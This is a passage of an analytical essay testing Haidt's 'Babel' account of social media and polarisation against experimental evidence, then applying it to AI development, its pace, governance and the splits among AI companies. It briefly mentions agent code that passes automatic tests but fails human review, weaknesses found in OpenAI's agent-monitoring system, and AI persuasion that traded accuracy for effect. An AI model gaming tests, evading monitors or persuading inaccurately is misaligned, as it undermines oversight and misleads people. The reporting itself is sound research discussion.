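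An engineer who had worked on Retweet later compared it to handing a four-year-old a loaded weapon. Haidt thinks a dart gun is a better comparison, since a cruel post hurts but does not kill. He cites eight studies by Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found that going online let a hostile few reach far more victims, who then withdrew, but did not make most people more hostile. In a survey of 8,000 Americans, people at the political extremes were also the most likely to have shared political content in the past year. The figure was 70 per cent for the most left-wing group, which made up 8 per cent of the population, and 56 per cent for the most right-wing group, which made up 6 per cent.

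Both groups direct many of their attacks at their own side, which is why Haidt says that Babel is not a story about tribalism. Republicans sent death threats to Republican election officials who would not overturn the 2020 result. Professors and editors on the left stopped criticising ideas they thought were wrong because they feared their colleagues and students. The splits therefore run through parties, universities, companies and families as well as between red and blue America. An institution whose members are afraid to disagree can no longer find its mistakes, which is what Haidt means by calling the decade "stupid".

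This argument connects the claim that wisdom lags behind technology to the claim that social media divided its users. Companies gave a billion people the power to punish strangers before anyone had worked out what a fair punishment would be. The result looks rather like the public-goods games in Athens and Muscat, where players often fined the people who had given most.

Social media may have made the division in American politics worse or changed its character, but it cannot have started it, because the division came first. Haidt partly admits this difficulty for his argument. The parties in Congress began to draw apart in the 1970s, and he thinks Fox News and the Republican leader Newt Gingrich sharpened the conflict in the 1990s. Ordinary voters also drew apart. Political scientists ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100, and call the gap between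 the two ratings affective polarisation. In the United States that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades.

### A unity the story warns against

The reply in Law & Liberty argues that Haidt reverses the story's meaning by treating the tower's fall as the only problem, when in Genesis the project itself is the mistake. The builders believed that better bricks could lift them above human limits, and people who all speak and think alike seldom ask one another hard questions. Genesis soon turns from this huge project to Abraham and his family, which the reply takes as advice to improve people before improving their tools.

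Haidt gives his critics some grounds for this criticism. He looks back warmly on the moment when people were closest to being "one people", and quotes the former CIA analyst Martin Gurri on the old mass audience, which saw itself in a single gigantic mirror. But he does not want everyone to agree. He thinks that courts, newspapers and universities work by setting people with different views against each other, and he complains that social media has made disagreement inside them dangerous. He and his critic both fear a society in which nobody dares to object, but they differ over whether unity or fragmentation is more likely to produce it.

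The reply also accuses Haidt of trusting in technological remedies. The accusation fits his proposal to make posts harder to share repeatedly, but not his proposals for open primary elections and neutral panels to draw electoral districts. Those are changes to institutions, and would count as institutional wisdom if they worked.

### Ages and countries

In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro combined eight measures of polarisation among Americans and found that it had grown more among people over 65 than among those under 40, although the older group used social media far less. If social media drives people apart, those who use it most should have changed most.

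The same economists later compared twelve rich democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States. It rose more slowly in five others and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden, where people also took up Facebook and smartphones. So social media alone is not enough to make supporters of rival parties more hostile to each other.

Neither comparison fully rules out social media as a cause of division. A retired man who has never used Twitter may watch a news programme that takes its stories from there. Most of those four decades came before 2009, so a long decline in division could hide a recent rise. A country with two parties may also be easier to divide than one with seven.

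In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues published a review of 496 studies on digital media and democracy. Haidt had cited an early draft in support of his argument. In established democracies, people who used digital media more tended to trust institutions less and to be more polarised. In autocracies and newer democracies, researchers more often found benefits, such as greater political knowledge and participation. People whose press is censored have a lot to gain from uncensored news online. Most of the studies report correlations, however, and people who already loathe the other party may spend more time reading about it.

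### Leaving Facebook

An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gives up social media. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had agreed to stop using the platform temporarily if paid. A randomly chosen 27 per cent received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, while the rest received $25 to stay away for one week.

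Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Allcott and colleagues count both results as null because they were testing many outcomes and had set a stricter threshold for statistical significance in advance. They mention that affective polarisation has risen by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so if the effect is real, leaving Facebook for six weeks undid about a year and a half of the increase. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories. They spent some of the free time on other social apps, so the study tested giving up one platform rather than all social media.

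Earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results. Before the 2018 midterm elections, people who left Facebook for four weeks moved 0.10 standard deviations closer together on political issues, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. In Bosnia, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) asked people to leave Facebook for the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought worse of other ethnic groups afterwards than those who stayed, mainly if they lived among their own group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where these people encountered other groups. The study was small, but it suggests that a platform may not have the same effect everywhere.

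### The experiments inside Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also changed what people saw while they stayed online. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, showed users the newest posts first. In a companion study, Guess and others removed all reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from people and pages that shared the user's politics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports the effects of removing political adverts.

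| Change to the feed | Users | Length | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| No political adverts | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | None detected |

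The experiment on reshared posts comes closest to testing Haidt's argument, because it removed most of the posts that the "Share" button adds to a person's feed. Users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and learned less about current events, but they disliked the other party as much as before.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce the amount of untrustworthy news people saw. Users with ordinary feeds therefore saw less of it than usual, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a chronological feed. This is a reasonable worry about that comparison, but it does less to explain why three other changes also made no difference.

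### Changing which posts people see

The experiments on Meta's platforms changed the source or order of posts regardless of how hostile they were. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied hostility directly. They did not need the platform's permission because volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds on X, formerly Twitter, and sent them to a language model. The model marked any political post that contained at least four of eight kinds of content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. About one in ten posts in an ordinary feed met this threshold.

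In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, and the extension changed their feeds for the last seven days. In one half of the experiment, it moved the marked posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a comparison group did. They ended the week 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale. In the other half, the extension added an average of about eleven marked posts a day, and people became 2.5 points colder. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

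A change of two points equals about three years of the American trend, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to about four points. Piccardi and colleagues gave the final survey a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Still, similar shifts in opposite directions are hard to attribute to chance, and the experiment is the best evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile.

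Another of their results fits Haidt's argument less well. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Other researchers have found that hostility does attract clicks, so this part of his argument is plausible but unsettled.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm that X actually used. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people switched and others kept the feed they had.

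Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect how people felt about the parties. Switching it on moved opinions on questions such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump to the right by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users generally kept following the same accounts after they went back to a chronological feed.

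This helps to explain the null results from 2020. Nearly everyone on Facebook had used the algorithmic feed for years before the researchers switched it off, and by then it may already have influenced whom they followed and what they thought. Switching it off would not reveal any effects that had become permanent.

X's algorithm also changed where people got their information. News organisations' posts made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but 11 per cent of the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 per cent. This gives some support to Haidt's claim that platforms weaken shared stories. The shift in opinion seems to have been mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the algorithm could push the two sides further apart on the issues without making either dislike the other more.

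*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which ran for six months around the 2024 election and covered 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. The researchers held a competition for new ways of ordering a feed, chose three entries and added two of their own. One of the five moved posts showing compassion or curiosity up the feed and insults down. Another mixed in articles from 95 reliable news organisations with varied politics.

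Taken together, the new feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person with a new feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary feed about 50.8 per cent of the time. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, which is the amount it usually grows in two and a half years. The estimated effect of each of the five feeds was a reduction, but only the two described here had a statistically significant effect on their own, of a little over 0.04 standard deviations each.

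Stray and colleagues found that trust in people in general also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for political violence and empathy for the other side did not change. Users reported slightly worse experiences, especially if their feed contained extra news or posts that challenged their stereotypes. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X, so a calmer feed does not necessarily ruin a platform's business.

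The estimated effects of leaving Facebook and of using a better feed are almost the same, at 0.031 and 0.027, though newspapers could report that the first did nothing and the second reduced polarisation. The indexes and methods differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. What a person sees on social media probably has a small effect on their own hostility, and an experiment needs thousands of people to detect it.

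### One feed and a whole society

Haidt's argument is about how a whole country changed over ten years, which no experiment on individual users can measure. Suppose social media has made Americans ten points colder towards the other party. One point comes from each person's own feed, and the other nine come from politicians who have learned to perform for Twitter, journalists who report the performance, and friends who repeat it over dinner. A woman who closes her account escapes only the first point, because she still lives among the same politicians, journalists and friends. The comparison group does too, so the experiment will find an effect of only one point.

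Now suppose that social media caused only one point of the rise, and that cable television and changes in the parties caused the rest. The experiment will again find an effect of one point, so its result fits Haidt's view and the view that he has blamed the wrong cause equally well. Social media may have a larger effect that the experiment could not detect, but the experiment is not evidence of one.

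Stray and colleagues expect their feeds would do more good if a platform gave them to everybody, because calmer users would share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write angry ones. That is plausible, but people who enjoy a fight might move to another platform, and skilled provocateurs might learn to sound compassionate. Small effects may also add up over time, as Philine Widmer, who worked on the study of X, suggests in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. She calls the effects small but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. The effects could equally level off, as those of advertising often do once everyone has seen the advert, and seven weeks or even six months of data is too little to tell which will happen.

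Comparing whole places, as Rubin did with cities that had a printing press and cities that didn't, addresses the question more directly. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the arrival of fast mobile internet in the regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, using surveys of more than 800,000 people. Confidence in government fell as coverage spread, unless the government censored the internet. This method includes effects on people who never go online, and the result supports Haidt's claim that trust in institutions has suffered. But mobile internet brings much more than social media, and some of the lost confidence came from people learning about real corruption. People who lost confidence for that reason became wiser, even if their countries became harder to govern.

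Most of the experiments also measure how people feel about the other party, whereas Haidt's main complaint is about fear and silence within parties, universities and companies. Nobody has removed social media from randomly chosen university departments to see whether their members argue more freely. In surveys reported by James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland, about 40 per cent of Americans did not feel free to speak their minds in 2019, compared with 13 per cent in 1954. That rise fits Haidt's description, but part of it came before social media existed.

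The evidence for the group claim is mixed. Piccardi's experiment shows that contempt for an opposing group can spread through a feed, while the Bosnian study suggests that a feed can also provide limited contact between groups that rarely meet.

### Users and builders

Almost all of this research concerns people who use social media, whereas the builders of Babel and the atomic scientists were divided over something they had made themselves. Staff at the social media companies have quarrelled too. In June 2020 hundreds of Facebook employees stopped work for a day because the company had left up a post by Donald Trump that they thought threatened protesters with violence. The following year Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and the press, and accused Facebook of putting profit before safety.

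Both disputes were about what the platform should allow, the kind of split the division claim predicts when a technology develops faster than its rules. But the company employed tens of thousands of people, and most of them stayed and kept building.

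## Artificial intelligence as a current test

Unlike Facebook's staff, the people who build advanced AI have split several times, and some now argue in public about whether to slow down. AI also allows an unusually direct test of the claim that wisdom lags behind technology, because outsiders measure how fast AI improves and each government response has a date.

### How fast AI research is moving

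METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the longest software tasks they can finish about half the time. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in February 2026. The length therefore doubled roughly every five months.

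Even specialists have underestimated how quickly AI is improving. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, as Cotra admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that guess looked much too conservative. The 12-hour figure is rough, since the test contains few tasks that long and the data fit anything from 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also from METR, reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure too. That makes it harder to foresee what AI will be able to do, at a time when institutions need more foresight.

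If AI speeds up AI research, the pace itself will rise. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

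Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much more research labour Anthropic would need to double the rate at which its models improve. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, so that output is the square root of their product, tripling the output with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

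Cotra acknowledges that this chain of assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two. METR's figures cover tasks with clear answers, and may be a poor guide to messier work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI research has sped up more than he expected, but thinks a shortage of computers for experiments could still slow the research later.

### How quickly institutions responded

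Anthropic's safety policy already had a threshold for this situation. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR used one of the report's indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected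 from future models.

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged it almost four months late. With progress moving twice as fast, that delay would equal nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. The rule was ready in time, but Anthropic was responsible for applying a rule that would constrain Anthropic itself.

Governments had further to go. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Their main responses in 2026 were these:

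| Date | Response | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| June | A US executive order called for a voluntary scheme giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release | No |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July | Yes |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards | No |
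| 30 November | Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI | No, it is only a proposal |

The export controls don't fit the comparison with Treebeard. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Fable 5, because it already had the legal power to do so. It is harder to judge whether it acted wisely. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, argues that the government now licenses models in practice, although the executive order says it does not require licenses. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not explain how the scheme worked, which leaves outsiders unable to point out mistakes in rules they cannot see.

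The Manchester Compact is a more considered but much slower response. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to win agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. At the rate since 2023, the tasks that models can finish would become more than five times as long in a year.

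Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) quotes the institute as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The institute also reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

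The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A California law signed the next month requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws are binding and require disclosure and risk management, but neither limits how fast companies can develop AI.

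Measured in years, governments have not been especially slow to respond to AI. Ten years have passed since Amodei helped write an early paper on its risks in 2016, compared with the 13 between the first warning about CFCs in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But CFCs did not change in those 13 years, while the models that a 2027 agreement would have to govern do not exist yet. When a technology keeps speeding up, institutions that take a fixed time to respond fall further behind it. This is some of the best current evidence for the gap claim, at least for institutions.

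### The argument over pacing

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and would let the government hold back models that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent a cycle in which AI builds its own successors and people no longer understand the results. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

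Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the passage reprinted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

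The forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), they estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland expects more from a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

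These numbers come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the six weeks. They also measure only how much later the danger arrives, whereas Anthropic delayed mainly to prepare for it. Gan estimates that a laboratory can halve its risk in 2.9 months if it uses all its computers for safety work. At that rate, six weeks would cut the risk by at most 28 per cent, a worthwhile reduction but far less than Gan's hypothetical laboratory needed.

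Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause now and then negotiate. Amodei calls the strategy behind Anthropic a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company with good safety practices puts pressure on its rivals to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who has long warned about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to do this, which induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

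These people understand one another well. They quote each other at length and agree on several of the proposals, including outside testing. They disagree about how much danger there is and what a rival would do, much as Franck and Compton did in 1945.

### Why the builders split

OpenAI began in 2015, partly because founders such as Elon Musk did not trust Google to control powerful AI. People who left OpenAI have since started three competing companies. Musk left its board in 2018 and later started xAI. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

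According to a common story, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disliked its deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was about how to do such things. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own. This is one side's account, given years later by the head of a competing firm.

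Technical companies also split for ordinary reasons. In 1957 eight engineers left the physicist William Shockley's laboratory because they found him impossible to work for, and they founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them later left Fairchild and founded Intel. Few people would blame either split on a lack of rules for transistors. So the founding of Anthropic is, by itself, weak evidence for the division claim.

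To avoid a race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building human-level AI first. But the charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualified, and it was unlikely to choose one started by people who had just left over a disagreement.

A lack of agreed rules may have mattered more in a dispute in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was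 told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be largely true, because a researcher can reveal something he should not have while doing the work he was hired to do. Outsiders cannot tell, because the evidence that would settle the matter is confidential. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring how AI models reason, written by about forty people from organisations that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so OpenAI lost two people with experience of getting rival companies to work together.

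Anthropic had settled a similar question about secrets in advance. It could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR published its conclusions with a list of what it could not discuss, and nobody lost a job. Two companies are a very small sample, and their disputes were not identical, but the split came where people disagreed about what the rules allowed, as the division claim predicts.

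### Rivalry, money and China

Tegmark and the race models suggest that even wise developers might race if they could not trust each other to stop. Amodei says six weeks is a long delay because rivals are close, and better judgment at Anthropic would not change how close they are.

Money can divide people or hold them together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at some $86 billion, and they would have lost a great deal of money if it had collapsed. They may also have admired Altman. Either way, OpenAI kept nearly all of its employees through a crisis about trust and safety.

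Competition between countries limits how much restraint any company will accept. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the American lead over China is seldom more than 6 to 12 months. In the 1940s neither Washington nor Moscow would give up an advantage before the other did. This time there is some contact, as the American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

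These causes explain the race better than any lack of wisdom among the builders. A lack of institutional wisdom still matters, because a law or treaty binding every competitor would let each slow down without falling behind the others. So the rivalry helps keep wisdom behind technology, and that gap gives the rivals more to disagree about.

### What competitors do together

The builders of AI cooperate more than the Babel image implies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. In 2026 two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

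METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and interviewed about fifteen employees there. The arrangement had limits besides the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One of METR's investigators had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also points out that it could lose future access to a company by criticising the company's redactions.

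The White House accord is the broadest of the shared commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment, players did well when they could talk and best when they had also agreed on fines. So far, the AI companies are like the players who could talk but had not agreed on fines.

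### Building without a shared understanding

Programmers who use AI agents may be losing a common language without any quarrel. Ronacher says that a software project's shared language is its developers' common understanding of how the parts fit together, which compromises they made and what must always remain true. Developers seldom write all of this down, and they keep it alive through code reviews and casual conversation. They used to notice a misunderstanding because it made the next change painful, but agents don't experience that pain, so developers lose the warning.

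Suppose a bank's software was written on the assumption that no balance can fall below zero. One developer's agent adds overdrafts, while another's builds an interest calculator that relies on the old assumption. Each change passes its own tests, and the team keeps building until the fault appears months later, when neither developer remembers what the agents did.

Some studies come close to testing whether this happens. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, and the trial measured speed. In a smaller part of the same research, which is closer to Ronacher's point, an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review, evidently because reviewers wanted something the tests did not cover.

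For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then quizzed them to measure their understanding of it. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code, so the loss depends on how people use the tool.

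Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), based on a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviews with 53, comes closest to providing evidence about teams. Some said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, while others worked with people much as before. These findings are the impressions of staff at the company that makes Claude.

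None of these studies measures whether the members of a team still understand their software in the same way. A researcher could find out by asking each member separately what a proposed change would break, both before and after the team adopts agents, and comparing the members' answers each time. If the answers differ more after the team adopts agents, while the team produces more code, Ronacher is right. Until somebody does this, his account is plausible but unproven.

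### Whether AI can help people agree

AI might also repair some of the understanding it erodes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who hoped people could reach agreement through fair public argument.

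Small groups of people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system held a simulated election among the drafts and showed the group the most successful ones. Members criticised the winner, and the system revised it by the same process.

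The research had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their views also tended to move closer together. The successful statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of only repeating the majority's opinion. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

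The 56 per cent is a modest majority, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The machine also does not check facts, so if five people share a false belief about immigration, it can help them write a statement of that belief that all five will endorse. Agreement reduces fragmentation, but it counts as wisdom only if the group has judged well.

A 2025 experiment reintroduced factual judgment. On X, users can propose a note for a misleading post, but the platform shows it only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. On 91 per cent of posts with proposed notes, no note meets this standard. In *Supernotes*, Soham De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine the proposed notes into new ones and select those most likely to win support from different sides. People had already collected the facts, and the model helped them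 to word those facts acceptably. Participants preferred the new notes to the best existing note 75 per cent of the time.

People may not want such help. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about taking part in political discussions. They were less willing to join one run with AI, and expected it to be worse. The reluctance was weaker among people who already thought well of AI, so using an AI mediator might discourage sceptics of AI from attending, which would be a serious flaw in an assembly about AI.

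The skill that lets AI find common ground can also be used to push people towards a chosen view. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had language models argue about politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, by Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud (2025), accepts AI as a way to explore what a public might agree on but warns against letting it produce binding decisions.

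A mediator like this probably could not settle the argument over pacing. The people in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a company that agrees to slow down may lose its lead. It is also unclear who would supply the mediator, because any agreement on AI would have to bind Google DeepMind, which built the best-known one.
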